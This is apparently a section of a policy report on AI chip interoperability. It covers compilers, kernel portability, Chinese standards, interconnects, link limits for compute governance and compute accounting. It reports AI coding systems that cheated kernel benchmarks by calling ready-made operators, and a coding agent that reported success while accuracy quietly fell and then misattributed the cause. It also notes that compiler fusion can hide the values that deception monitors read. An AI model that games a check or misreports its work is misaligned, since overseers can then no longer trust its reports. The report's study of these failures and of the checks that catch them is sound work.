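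MLIR, often mentioned alongside StableHLO, is a kit for building compilers. Each group that uses it defines its own "dialects", sets of operations for particular stages of compilation. StableHLO is one such dialect, and Meta built the MTIA-2i compiler with MLIR. Edelsohn and colleagues point out that MLIR dialects lack a formal specification and that the programming interfaces of MLIR and LLVM are unstable. Two compilers built with MLIR may therefore accept none of the same programs, so requiring "MLIR support" in a purchasing rule would guarantee almost no compatibility.

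### Kernel languages

OpenCL is the most formally standardised of the kernel languages, with a written specification and a conformance programme. Ashbaugh (2026), in *OpenCL*, describes version 3.1 for the Khronos working group. The main change in 3.1 is that every device must accept SPIR-V, a compact intermediate format, so other languages can compile to SPIR-V and run wherever OpenCL runs. *The OpenCL SPIR-V Environment Specification* (Khronos, 2026) defines the details. Ashbaugh expects Arm, Imagination, Intel, Qualcomm and others to adopt 3.1 this year.

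OpenCL's weakness for AI is matrix multiplication. It provides access to a chip's matrix circuits only through an extension that the working group is still finalizing, and extensions for bfloat16, 8-bit floating-point and microscaling formats are at an earlier stage. A program that uses only core OpenCL can compute $XW$ on any conforming device, but it will probably leave the fastest part of the chip idle. Conformance can also mean less than a buyer might assume. Nvidia announced that its GPUs conform to OpenCL 3.0, but its implementation consists of everything in version 1.2, from 2011, plus some optional features.

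Programmers who prefer C++ can use SYCL, which often runs on top of OpenCL. SYCL is part of oneAPI, a set of specifications and libraries that Intel developed and contributed to the UXL Foundation. Intel's *Unified Acceleration (UXL) Foundation* describes an open body within the Linux Foundation whose steering members have equal votes. The foundation aims to let developers write code without having to think about which processor it will run on. Intel would gain from this because it sells far fewer AI accelerators than Nvidia, but the foundation's governance limits Intel's control.

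OpenCL lists FPGAs among its target devices, but OpenCL code is not very portable to them. A kernel can compile for a GPU in seconds, while FPGA tools may need hours to turn one into a circuit. A kernel that spreads work over thousands of GPU threads may also produce a circuit that is very slow or too large for the chip, so engineers usually rewrite it. The rule that devices must accept SPIR-V suits software that compiles kernels while a program runs, which is hard to do for an FPGA. Ashbaugh's list of expected adopters doesn't name AMD or Altera, the two largest FPGA makers. A graph format such as ONNX suits FPGAs better because it gives the tools the whole network before they lay out a circuit, though they still need a circuit design for every operator in the file.

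Triton currently matters most for AI, since TorchInductor generates Triton code and vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, includes hand-written Triton kernels. Triton has separate compiler backends for Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs, so the same kernel can run on all three, but *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) notes that it won't run equally fast on each without tuning for the chip.

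MTIA-2i is a harder test because it is so unlike a GPU. Zhu and colleagues moved 16 Triton kernels to it, and 11 worked well enough to use without a rewrite. Of the other five, two calculated memory addresses in a way the chip's data-movement unit couldn't handle. One gave results outside the accepted tolerance because MTIA-2i handles mixed number formats differently from a GPU. The last two needed a new strategy to run fast.

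Some kernels also relied on behaviour that Triton leaves undefined. Triton works on blocks of fixed size, so a kernel that reads 1,000 numbers into a block of 1,024 must mask the last 24 positions. Some GPU compilers fill those positions with zeros. Meta's compiler left whatever was already in memory, so a kernel that summed the whole block could add 24 leftover numbers to the total. Because these kernels had worked on GPUs, their programmers had little reason to suspect a mistake. A written standard with conformance tests could have forced a decision about what masked positions contain.

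### Measured portability

Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, provided the best-known figures on how much breaks when code moves to a different chip. They ran PyTorch's own tests for 63 of its functions, and 44% of the functions failed wholly or partly on a TPU, compared with 8% on a GPU. Of the functions that ran on both, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. The worst case was a sorting function that took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU. In JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, only 3% of the functions tested failed on the TPU.

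Those numbers describe PyTorch 1.12 and are now out of date. Simpson reports that TorchTPU supports about 450 operators and that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, run on it without changes. On MTIA-2i, Zhu and colleagues extracted every combination of operator, datatype and grid size from ten of Meta's models, and 94.5% of the inference tests passed. Most of the failures came from hardware limits. Both results come from companies measuring their own chips, and a model that runs does not necessarily produce correct output.

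In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) also checked whether the converted code gave the right results. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, move ten PyTorch research projects from an Nvidia L4 GPU to a Google TPU, mostly through the older PyTorch/XLA. Nine of the ten failed on the first run of the modified code. Eight eventually preserved the original research's main claim or, where the original code had already fallen short of it, matched the GPU's result. One completed its run but lost too much accuracy, and one never finished. The median difference in final scores between the two chips was 0.43% across the nine that finished. Five runs took less time on the TPU and four took more, although one of the five was shorter only because training stopped early.

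The failures are more informative than the final scores. Of 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of those produced no error message. The most common cause was PyTorch/XLA's recording method, which could make the compiler restart repeatedly while the program appeared to run normally. This wastes money, but the slowdown is noticeable. In other cases, a library changed the calculation itself. One project kept training with outdated copies of its weights.

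An extra experiment on four TPU chips shows how small such a change can be. Training software often "clips" the gradient, meaning that it shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. The GPU clipped the average gradient of all 32 examples in a batch. On the TPUs, each chip clipped the gradient of its own eight examples, and only then did the software average the four. Suppose the four gradients are 4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and the limit is 1. Then

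$$\text{GPU: } \min\!\left(1, \tfrac{4+0.4+0.4+0.4}{4}\right) = 1 \qquad \text{TPUs: } \tfrac{1+0.4+0.4+0.4}{4} = 0.55$$

and the model takes a step about half as large. The real run finished without a warning, the agent reported success, and accuracy fell from 86.53% to 84.89%. The agent later blamed the TPU's number format. Sun and colleagues could rule that out, because a single TPU with the same format had matched the GPU. They consider the clipping a plausible cause rather than a proven one.

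TorchTPU did better on a related task. It trained a model 1.86 times as fast as the GPU and at 25% lower cost. This took 28 lines of new executable code and no changes to the original files. But two older libraries didn't recognise the new device and placed the model on the CPU without warning until the agent noticed. Some of TorchTPU's advantage over PyTorch/XLA may come from its run using a much newer version of PyTorch.

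Version differences generally complicate this kind of measurement. *Meganeura* (2026) compares PyTorch with a project that runs models through the graphics interfaces Vulkan and Metal. The four machines used in the comparison had to run different versions of PyTorch, from 2.10 to 2.13, because each chipmaker's releases lag by a different amount.

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison for Chinese chips. It tested how well AI systems could write Triton kernels for 110 PyTorch operators on six platforms, including chips from Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX. One system, AutoKernel, succeeded on 87% of the operators on Nvidia's hardware and 25% on Iluvatar's. These rates depend on both the AI system and the chip's software. The AI models were presumably trained on far more Nvidia code than Iluvatar code, so the gap probably overstates the chip's shortcomings.

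### China's national standards

China has many chipmakers and several frameworks of its own, so adapting every framework to every chip takes a lot of work. Six frameworks and 20 kinds of chip need 120 adapters if each pair has its own, but only 26 if they all share one interface. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 46069.1-2025* (2025) describes this "M×N" problem as a major obstacle to AI applications. ISO and IEC had no binding set of common operators in 2024, and China has since issued its own national sets as voluntary "GB/T" standards.

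The broadest standard is *GB/T 45280-2025*, from China's State Administration for Market Regulation, in force since February 2025. It defines separate interfaces for describing a model's graph, describing operators, and managing the accelerator while a program runs. It also contains accuracy requirements, a binding list of operator definitions, and methods for testing whether a product conforms. Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Enflame and Intel's Chinese subsidiary helped draft it. Nvidia and AMD are not among the drafters.

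Companion standards cover the neighbouring levels. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45079-2024* (2024) specifies how a framework should adapt to several hardware platforms for training and inference, but sets no requirements for the hardware. Its *GB/T 46345-2025* (2025) defines the interfaces of a deep-learning compiler, with a conformance test for each. GB/T 46069 covers operators in more detail and will have five parts. The part on basic mathematics took effect in March 2026 and includes a minimum set of operators, and the fifth part is planned as an automated test framework. GB/T 45280 has its own operator definitions, so chipmakers will need the two standards to agree.

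A draft that reaches further down into the chip specifies a unified way to program CPUs, GPUs and dedicated accelerators in parallel. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standardization, reports that the draft received "overwhelmingly negative feedback" because its requirements were unrealistic and exceeded the capabilities of many major chipmakers. The report followed a workshop on 14 April 2026 that reviewed ten drafts, including two on clusters of mixed chips, though some of the feedback may date from a committee meeting the previous December. The makers objected even though the draft is only a guidance document, which they would not have been required to follow.

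MTIA-2i suggests why they objected. An operator standard specifies the result and leaves the method to the chip maker. A programming model also prescribes how programmers divide up the work, and a thread-based model suits a GPU far better than a chip whose cores send commands to fixed-function units. Meta needed a new compiler and several additions to Triton to support just one such chip. Smaller Chinese makers may not have enough engineers to do the same.

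### CUDA or an open interface?

Developers have good reasons to stay with CUDA. Nvidia designs the chips, the language and the libraries, so it releases new circuits and the means to program them together. When it added matrix circuits to its GPUs in 2017, CUDA gave programmers access to them the same year. The OpenCL group is still finishing its equivalent. Ashbaugh presents this pace as deliberate, since members try out features as extensions and standardize only those that have proved useful. As a result, the core of OpenCL is widely supported but years behind the hardware.

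Nvidia's libraries are also very fast. Zang and colleagues had Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, write Triton replacements for 50 routines from cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library. Of these, 94% were correct, but the correct ones ran on average at about half the original speed. Newer models may well do better.

CUDA's users depend on one supplier, Nvidia, so rivals have built tools that translate CUDA code for other chips. AMD's HIPify converts it to AMD's similar language, HIP, and chipStar compiles both CUDA and HIP to SPIR-V. The developers of these tools have to keep up with every change Nvidia makes to CUDA, but have no say in those changes.

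Coding agents are making it cheaper to end this dependence. In Sun and colleagues' study, the agent's work cost between $2 and $23 per project and needed an average of 2.4 human interventions. These figures exclude failed runs and the work of checking the results. If rewriting code becomes almost free, most of the work of changing chips will be checking whether the new version is correct. A precise shared definition of each operator would help with that more than another programming language would.

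PyTorch already serves in part as a common interface between models and chips. Google, Meta and Amazon all want PyTorch programs to run on their own chips, and Amazon opened a public beta of its version, TorchNeuron, in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026). Chipmakers now measure themselves against PyTorch's operator library, ATen, but counts of its size differ. Zhu and colleagues count more than 540 operators, of which almost 200 are core, while Zang and colleagues count over 900 callable functions, presumably because they include variants.

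An open interface can therefore work alongside CUDA. PyTorch calls CUDA kernels on Nvidia's chips and other kernels on other chips, and most model developers never see the difference. Opening up the kernel level would help competition, but the Chinese draft and OpenCL both suggest that it is slow and that chipmakers resist it. The operator level is a better place for a standard, because chipmakers can follow it without redesigning their chips and can add new circuits without waiting for a committee.

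### Logging and checking at a shared interface

A shared operator interface would give inspectors one place to record what a model computes. If the log for a matrix multiplication included the sizes of the two matrices, $m \times k$ and $k \times n$, an inspector could calculate that it took about $2mkn$ operations on any chip. At the kernel level, the same multiplication appears as thousands of small loads and sums that differ from chip to chip. An ONNX file would let an inspector examine a model's design before it runs, but not count how often anyone runs it.

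Engineers already keep such logs to make programs faster. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) links each PyTorch operator to the kernels that carried it out and to 20 measurements from the chip, such as running time and bytes read from memory. The tool depends on Nvidia's profiling software, and the available measurements vary even among Nvidia's chips. The Blackwell GPU in the experiments lacks one of the intended measurements, so the tool uses a substitute. A regulator would need a shorter list of measurements that every chipmaker could supply.

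Zang and colleagues also checked whether the logged work had happened. Some AI systems in their benchmark cheated by calling PyTorch's ready-made operator instead of writing a kernel. The benchmark scans the code for forbidden calls, then runs the program twice, the second time with the new kernel replaced by one that does nothing. If the output stays the same, the kernel wasn't doing the computation. Finally, the benchmark looks for traces of the kernel in the hardware profile, but only on Nvidia's chips, because the other platforms lack equivalent profiling tools. Across the two simplest test settings, the checks caught 43 shortcuts.

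The people running these checks controlled the machines, an advantage a regulator would lack. A company trying to hide a training run could edit its copy of PyTorch, or launch kernels directly through the driver and leave no entry in the log. The Chinese interface standards are designed for compatibility and don't address this. One of the drafts from the April workshop covers monitoring and security policies in AI computing centres, but each centre's own operator would run the management platform used for this.

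Safety teams usually have the company's cooperation, so an operator-level interface suits them better. They could compare a model's intermediate results on two chips operator by operator to find where the results diverge. Sun and colleagues' work suggests that a fixed tolerance won't be enough. Their agent was instructed to stop whenever early results on the two chips differed by more than a set amount, and six of the seven stops were false alarms. In one, the TPU's training error was 7% lower than the GPU's.

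Compilers can also make safety monitoring harder. Some safety monitors read a model's internal values while it runs to detect signs of deception or a forbidden topic. In the example at the start, a monitor might read $XW + b$ before ReLU removes the negative numbers. When TorchInductor merges the addition with ReLU, that value never reaches the GPU's main memory. The developer can tell the compiler to keep it, which slows the model somewhat, but has to do so again for each compiler the model passes through.

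## Links between chips from different makers

A shared operator interface helps a model run on one chip, but large models run on hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over links. The design of those links largely determines whether a buyer can combine chips from different makers. Regulators are also interested in the links, because limiting fast ones might stop a company from joining chips into a cluster big enough for the most dangerous kinds of training.

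### Why large models need many chips

Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an unusually public training run by Marin, an open research project. Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for any one token (a word or part of a word). The run uses 11 racks of 72 Nvidia GPUs for about three months and performs about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). One GPU working at the same pace would take almost 200 years, and it couldn't hold the model in its memory. Training software typically keeps about 16 bytes per parameter, or 8.6 terabytes for this model, which would fill the memory of more than 40 of these GPUs.

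Developers can divide the work in several ways. In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups average their gradients after every step. In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single matrix multiplication and must combine their partial results many times per step. Expert parallelism suits models like Marin's, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Different chips hold different parts of the model, and the software sends each token's data to the chips that need it. Marin's team had to write its own code for this because the existing tools for JAX on GPUs were immature.

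All three methods depend on collective operations, in which many chips combine their values. For example, in an all-reduce, every chip contributes a number and receives the total. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips exchange updates several times a second during training, so a slow link leaves them waiting. Adding chips makes this worse. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, a three-month run becomes inefficient beyond 2 × 10²⁸ operations, about 7,000 times the size of Marin's run.

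Engineers therefore keep the heaviest traffic within a small group of chips, often called a pod, connected by very fast "scale-up" links. Slower "scale-out" links connect the groups. In Nvidia's racks, a scale-up link called NVLink joins all 72 GPUs, and each GPU can send about 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s). A network port to other racks typically carries 50 or 100 GB/s. SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler* cites a 43% performance loss when the same training job runs over InfiniBand, a common scale-out network, instead of NVLink. SkyPilot sells software that keeps jobs on NVLink, but a large loss is plausible given the difference in speed.

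### Standards for modules and links

| Standard | What it connects | Speed in each direction | Who controls it | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Accelerator Module (OAM) | Accelerator modules on one board | Depends on the maker's link | Open Compute Project | In use |
| PCIe | Accelerators and CPUs | 128 GB/s for 16 lanes (version 6.0) | PCI-SIG, an industry group | In general use |
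| CXL | CPUs, accelerators and shared memory | Same as the PCIe version it runs on | CXL Consortium | In use, mainly for extra memory |
| UALink | Accelerators in a pod | 25 GB/s per lane | UALink Consortium | Version 2.0 came out in April |
| NVLink | Nvidia's GPUs in a rack | 900 GB/s per GPU (fifth generation) | Nvidia | In use, partly open to others |
| Ultra Ethernet | Servers and pods | 100 GB/s for an 800-gigabit port | Ultra Ethernet Consortium | Version 1.0 came out in June 2025 |
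| ITU-T F.AII | A framework, not a link | None | ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency | Dated 2025 |

OAM standardises the physical module. Accelerators used to differ so much in shape, wiring and cooling that a server might fit only one or two kinds. Meta's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules* proposed a standard module of 102 by 165 millimetres, with up to eight in a system. Each module can have seven links, enough to connect directly to all the others. But OAM lets each maker choose the protocol for those links, so two companies' modules could fit the same board and still be unable to exchange data. The proposal's 700-watt limit is also out of date, since AMD's MI355X, which uses the OAM format, draws up to 1,400 watts.

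PCIe connects nearly every accelerator to its CPU, and CXL builds on it to let processors share memory. In Converge Digest's *Kurtis Bowman, Chairman, UALink Consortium*, Bowman says both remain important for connections to the host computer but are less efficient for linking tightly coupled GPUs. He is promoting a competing link, but the speeds in the table support his claim.

UALink is the main attempt at an open scale-up link. UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 White Paper v3* (2025) lists Alibaba, AMD, Apple, Astera Labs, AWS, Cisco, Google, HPE, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Synopsys as promoters, but not Nvidia. More than 70 other companies have joined. ABI Research's *UALink versus NVLink* also counts Broadcom, a major maker of network chips, as a promoter, but it isn't on the consortium's list. UALink Consortium's *Specifications* limits a pod to 1,024 accelerators.

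Version 2.0 moves some arithmetic into the network (Converge Digest, *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance*, 2026). Synopsys' *Four Ways UALink 2.0 Advances AI Scale Up* explains that accelerators under version 1.0 exchange many separate messages to compute a sum, whereas the switches in version 2.0 can combine the values. This reduces traffic but complicates verification, because an inspector trying to reproduce a calculation would need to know the order and precision of additions in the switches as well as in the chips.

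Ultra Ethernet adapts ordinary Ethernet to AI and scientific computing. Lockwood's *Ultra Ethernet* names nine founding members, six of which also promote UALink, so the two groups are mostly dividing the work between them. Ultra Ethernet's three profiles are AI Base, AI Full and one for scientific computing. Buyers need to check which profile a product supports, since AI Full contains features that AI Base lacks.

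Nvidia has partly opened NVLink. Its NVLink Fusion programme, announced in May 2025, lets other companies connect their own CPUs or accelerators to NVLink, and Amazon has said that its Trainium4 chip will support it. Amazon is also a UALink promoter, so it seems not to have settled on one of the two. Nvidia still controls the NVLink specification, so NVLink could become a de facto standard as CUDA did.

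ITU is the only formal international body with an entry in the table. Its F.AII covers network, adaptation and security management requirements for links between accelerators in multimedia applications, according to ITU's *Hardware & Computing Power Benchmark*. "F.AII" is probably a working title, because ITU's finished recommendations have numbers, such as F.748.11.

### Training one model on several makers' chips

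Large companies already own AI chips from several makers. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman et al., 2026) explains that Meta runs Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own MTIA chips to cut costs and avoid dependence on one supplier. But such a company can still give each training run to one maker's chips. Splitting a single run between different makers' chips is harder, even if the chips have a common link.

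Chips from different makers need a communication library that works on all of them. Nvidia's library, NCCL, carries out collective operations between Nvidia's GPUs, and AMD and Huawei have their own equivalents. The chips must also use the same number format, because a gradient sent in one 8-bit format and read in another will change in magnitude. Sending gradients in bfloat16 avoids this problem but doubles the amount of data to transfer.

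The software also has to balance the work, because ordinary training waits for the slowest chip at every step. Suppose one group of chips can process 1,000 examples a second and another can process 600. If the software gives both the same number, they handle only 1,200 a second between them, or 75% of what they could do. Giving the faster group five-eighths of the examples solves this, but the software must then weight the gradients to match:

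$$g = \tfrac{5}{8}\, g_{\text{fast}} + \tfrac{3}{8}\, g_{\text{slow}}$$

A library that took a plain average would give each example on the slower chips 1.67 times as much influence as one on the faster chips, and training would continue without an error message.

Google has measured how much time a mixed cluster can lose to waiting, though only with its own chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters on eight groups of TPUs from two generations. The slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added a further 10% variation in speed. The chips spent 84% of their time on useful work when every group had to wait for the others, and 100% when they didn't have to wait.

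In the version without waiting, each group trains its own copy of the model. At each step, the group sends one twenty-fourth of its weights to a central program, which merges them with the other groups' weights and returns the result. The program gives more influence to groups that have processed more text. At first it often merged one group's weights at a time, and average scores on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Letting the program wait briefly for more groups' weights brought the average back to 37.0, and chip use stayed at 100%.

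This method would suit chips from different makers because the groups exchange weights over an ordinary data-centre network and each group can use its own kind of chip. However, Google's experiment didn't test the differences in kernels and arithmetic between makers.

China is drafting standards for mixed clusters, probably because its data centres buy from so many domestic makers. SESEC lists these among the drafts that experts reviewed in April 2026:

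- A unified communications library, with defined interfaces and conformance tests. This is meant to become a voluntary national standard.
- Mixed training, covering software architecture, functions and performance. It applies to chips from different makers but excludes different models from the same maker, so it wouldn't cover a cluster like Google's.
- Mixed inference, in which different accelerators serve the same large model.
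- "Superpods", large scale-up groups, with requirements for hardware, networks, software and security.

All except the library are guidance documents. SESEC attributes this to immature technology, a problem the committee had discussed in December 2025. The library is the most useful of the four for interoperability, because an independent laboratory could test whether a maker's product conforms to it.

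Mixed inference is generally easier than mixed training. A company can send whole requests to different chips, which then don't need to communicate. It can also use one chip to process the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and another to generate the answer, which depends more on memory speed. The first chip then has to pass its stored intermediate values to the second in a format both can use.

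### The fixed-set proposal

Frontier training needs fast links between many chips, while most inference needs only a few chips at a time. A limit on links could restrict large training runs without affecting most other uses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses two ways to impose such a limit.

In the "fixed set" approach, which Kulp and others proposed in 2024, the maker assembles chips into a pod and authorises each to use fast links only with the others in that pod, so communication with anything outside is slow. The chips check for unauthorised changes and stop working if they find any. A more flexible approach is an adjustable cap, where each chip verifies the identity of the chips it connects to and limits their number, and only a regulator or another trusted party can raise the limit. Both approaches depend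 on secure chip identities. A fixed set also makes repairs harder, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a replacement would need authorisation.

It isn't obvious which component should enforce the limit. Management software can already detect how a cluster is connected, but the owner may be able to alter the software. A switch or network card can detect only the devices directly attached to it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip and controlling who gets the keys. Nvidia's H100 has encryption circuits for its PCIe connection but would probably need more for NVLink.

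A shared link standard would make such a limit easier to write. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that existing management tools could enforce restrictions across every combination of equipment, because each supplier has different tools. UALink defines "accelerator" and "pod", and version 2.0 adds central management through common interfaces. A regulator could set a maximum number of accelerators per UALink pod, and a laboratory could test any maker's equipment against it. The regulator would have to set that number below UALink's own maximum of 1,024, because the whole Marin run used only 792 GPUs.

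An open standard also lets more companies build the equipment. If NVLink were the only fast link, a government would need one company to cooperate. With UALink, it would need every maker of compatible chips or switches to include the limit, and some of them may be in countries that don't require it. The limit would also have to cover a chip's PCIe and Ethernet connections, since they can carry data too.

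In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates chip-level limits on networking as "speculative", the lowest of four levels of feasibility, and limits on cluster size through external infrastructure as near-term. One idea, from an American government request for comment, was to allow less than 1 GB/s of bandwidth outside the pod. Ansari notes that nobody has published an analysis of what threshold would prevent frontier training without harming legitimate scientific computing. An American reporting rule, revoked in January 2025, combined a networking criterion of 100 gigabits per second (12.5 GB/s) with a threshold for computing power.

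### Training that needs less communication

The Marin model gives a rough idea of how much a 1 GB/s limit would slow training. At 16 bits each, its gradients take up about 1,070 gigabytes. If each of the 72 GPUs in a rack could send and receive 1 GB/s, the rack would need about 30 seconds to send its gradients and receive the average. Ordinary training exchanges gradients at every step, so if the calculations for one step take five seconds, it would run at about a seventh of its normal speed.

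A rack that spread the exchange over 24 steps, as Google's method does, would need only about 1.2 seconds of communication per step and could communicate while calculating, so the limit would hardly slow it down. A limit of 1 GB/s for the whole rack would be much stricter, because each exchange would take about 36 minutes, as long as some 430 steps. Even that might not be enough, because Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original 2023 DiLoCo method allowed up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. Compressing the data to 4 bits would also cut the exchange time by three-quarters.

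These methods use compute less efficiently, but the evidence on how much less is mixed. Epoch AI cites a study in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Douillard and colleagues found that eight groups matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Marin's model is almost 60 times as large, so that result may not carry over. But even a 1.5-fold penalty would be modest for a company determined to get around the limit.

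Training over the public internet is also improving. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving as they liked. It was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubted that internet runs would catch up this decade because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips.

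*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across several sites from communities that train over the internet. The fixed-set proposal is mainly vulnerable to the companies, which already have the chips and can lay fast cables between sites. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 GPUs in two data centres roughly 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed it had reached in a single data centre. Nvidia's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* (2026) describes the networking equipment the company now sells for this purpose. A link that fast would exceed a 1 GB/s limit, but the experiment shows that distance alone is no longer much of an obstacle.

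Reinforcement learning weakens the limit further. In this stage of training, a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Writing the answers is inference, so separate pods can do it and send back only text. They can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Epoch AI describes a 2025 project, INTELLECT-2, in which the computers that wrote answers used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. A fixed set would not limit most of that work.

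A limit on links would therefore probably slow a determined company rather than stop it. Requiring companies to report which chips are connected may be more useful, because a regulator could use the reports to check a company's claims about how much compute it used. The reports would have to cover every site that contributed to a run, including those connected only by slow links.

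## Measuring computation in a common unit

To check how much compute a company used, a regulator needs a unit that works for every chip the company owns. Export controls depend on a chip's rate, the number of operations it can perform per second, while safety laws depend on the total number of operations that went into training a model. Multiplying the export-control rate by time doesn't quite give the total used in safety laws, because the American export formula gives more weight to operations on longer numbers, while European and Californian laws count a 4-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one.

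### A score for each chip

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the country's export controls on chips, rates them by total processing performance (TPP). The formula dates from October 2023:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times R \times b$$

Here $R$ is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and $b$ is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Chipmakers count this as two operations, so the figure on the data sheet is normally $2R$. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the Bureau uses its highest score. Many data sheets also list a doubled rate for matrices in which half the numbers are zero, but the Bureau uses the ordinary rate.

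Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, work out the peak rate of Nvidia's H100 from its design. The chip has 132 processors, each of which can do 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and its matrix circuits run at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. That makes 989 trillion operations per second. The 8-bit rate is twice as high, at about 1,979 trillion, so the two scores are almost identical:

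$$989 \times 16 = 15{,}824 \qquad\qquad 1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832$$

Nvidia therefore can't lower the H100's score by quoting its speed in another format.

Under the October 2023 rule, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs an export licence for China and a number of other countries. That limit alone would encourage makers to sell several small chips instead of a large one, so the Bureau also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres (older, planar silicon doesn't count towards the area). A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the same control if its density is at least 5.92. The H100 has an area of 814 mm² and a density of about 19.

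Nvidia designed the H20, its chip for China, close to these limits. A lower tier of the rule covered most data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, and those above 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. But it could read its memory faster than an H100, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a language model writes text. The later ban covered chips with the H20's memory speed or link speed, which TPP doesn't measure.

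The formula also works less well for a chip that is disproportionately fast at 4 bits. Pedersen and colleagues give the GPU in Nvidia's GB200 a 16-bit rate of 2,500 trillion operations per second and a theoretical 4-bit rate four times as high, so its score is the same at both precisions. Nvidia's published figures for the later B300 are about 2,500 trillion at 16 bits, 5,000 trillion at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, which makes its 4-bit rate about six times its 16-bit rate.

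| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | No 4-bit circuits |
| GB200 (one GPU) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| B300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

Because the highest score counts, the B300 rates 50% above the GB200's GPU, although it trains models no faster in 16 bits. The higher score makes more sense for inference, which can often run in 4 bits. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips seem to have a similar imbalance at 8 bits. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov puts Rubin's 8-bit rate at 4.4 times its 16-bit rate, which would make its 8-bit score 2.2 times its 16-bit score.

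Such imbalances will probably become more common. A multiplier's size shrinks roughly with the square of the precision, but the formula reduces an operation's weight only in proportion to the bit length. A maker can therefore raise a chip's score without making the chip larger by using more of its silicon for short formats. A separate limit for each format would prevent this but make the rule more complicated.

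FPGAs are harder still to score, because the engineer's design determines how many multipliers work at once and how fast they run. Suppose an FPGA has 10,000 built-in multipliers and a maximum clock speed of 800 million cycles per second. Its theoretical maximum is 16 trillion operations per second. A real design might use 7,000 of the multipliers at half that clock speed, for 5.6 trillion. An engineer can also build extra 4-bit multipliers out of general logic blocks, and the number that fit depends on what else the circuit has to do. The Bureau asks for the highest rate that is theoretically possible, so the maker has to assume a configuration that may be impossible to build. For an inventory of a company's fleet, the rate of the configuration in use would be more informative, but it changes whenever an engineer loads a new configuration.

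### Counting the operations in a training run

The European Commission (2025) gives AI developers two ways to estimate the compute that went into a model. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

$$C = N \times T \times P \times U$$

$N$ is the number of chips, $T$ the training time in seconds, $P$ the peak rate of one chip and $U$ the utilisation, meaning the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve on average. For a mixed fleet, the developer can do this for each kind of chip and add the results. Take a 90-day run (7.8 million seconds) on two kinds of chip, both working in 16 bits:

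| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Peak rate at 16 bits (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Utilisation | 40% | 50% |
| Operations in 90 days | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 × 10²⁵ |

The total is 2.6 × 10²⁵. If the person filling in the form takes chip B's 8-bit peak of 10¹⁵ from the data sheet but leaves the utilisation at 50%, chip B's contribution doubles and the total rises to 3.4 × 10²⁵, which is 29% too high. This mistake alone would be within the 30% margin of error that the Commission accepts. Chip B's utilisation is 25% when measured against its 8-bit peak, and using that figure would have given the correct total. A company should therefore have to state the number format beside every peak rate and use the same peak to calculate utilisation.

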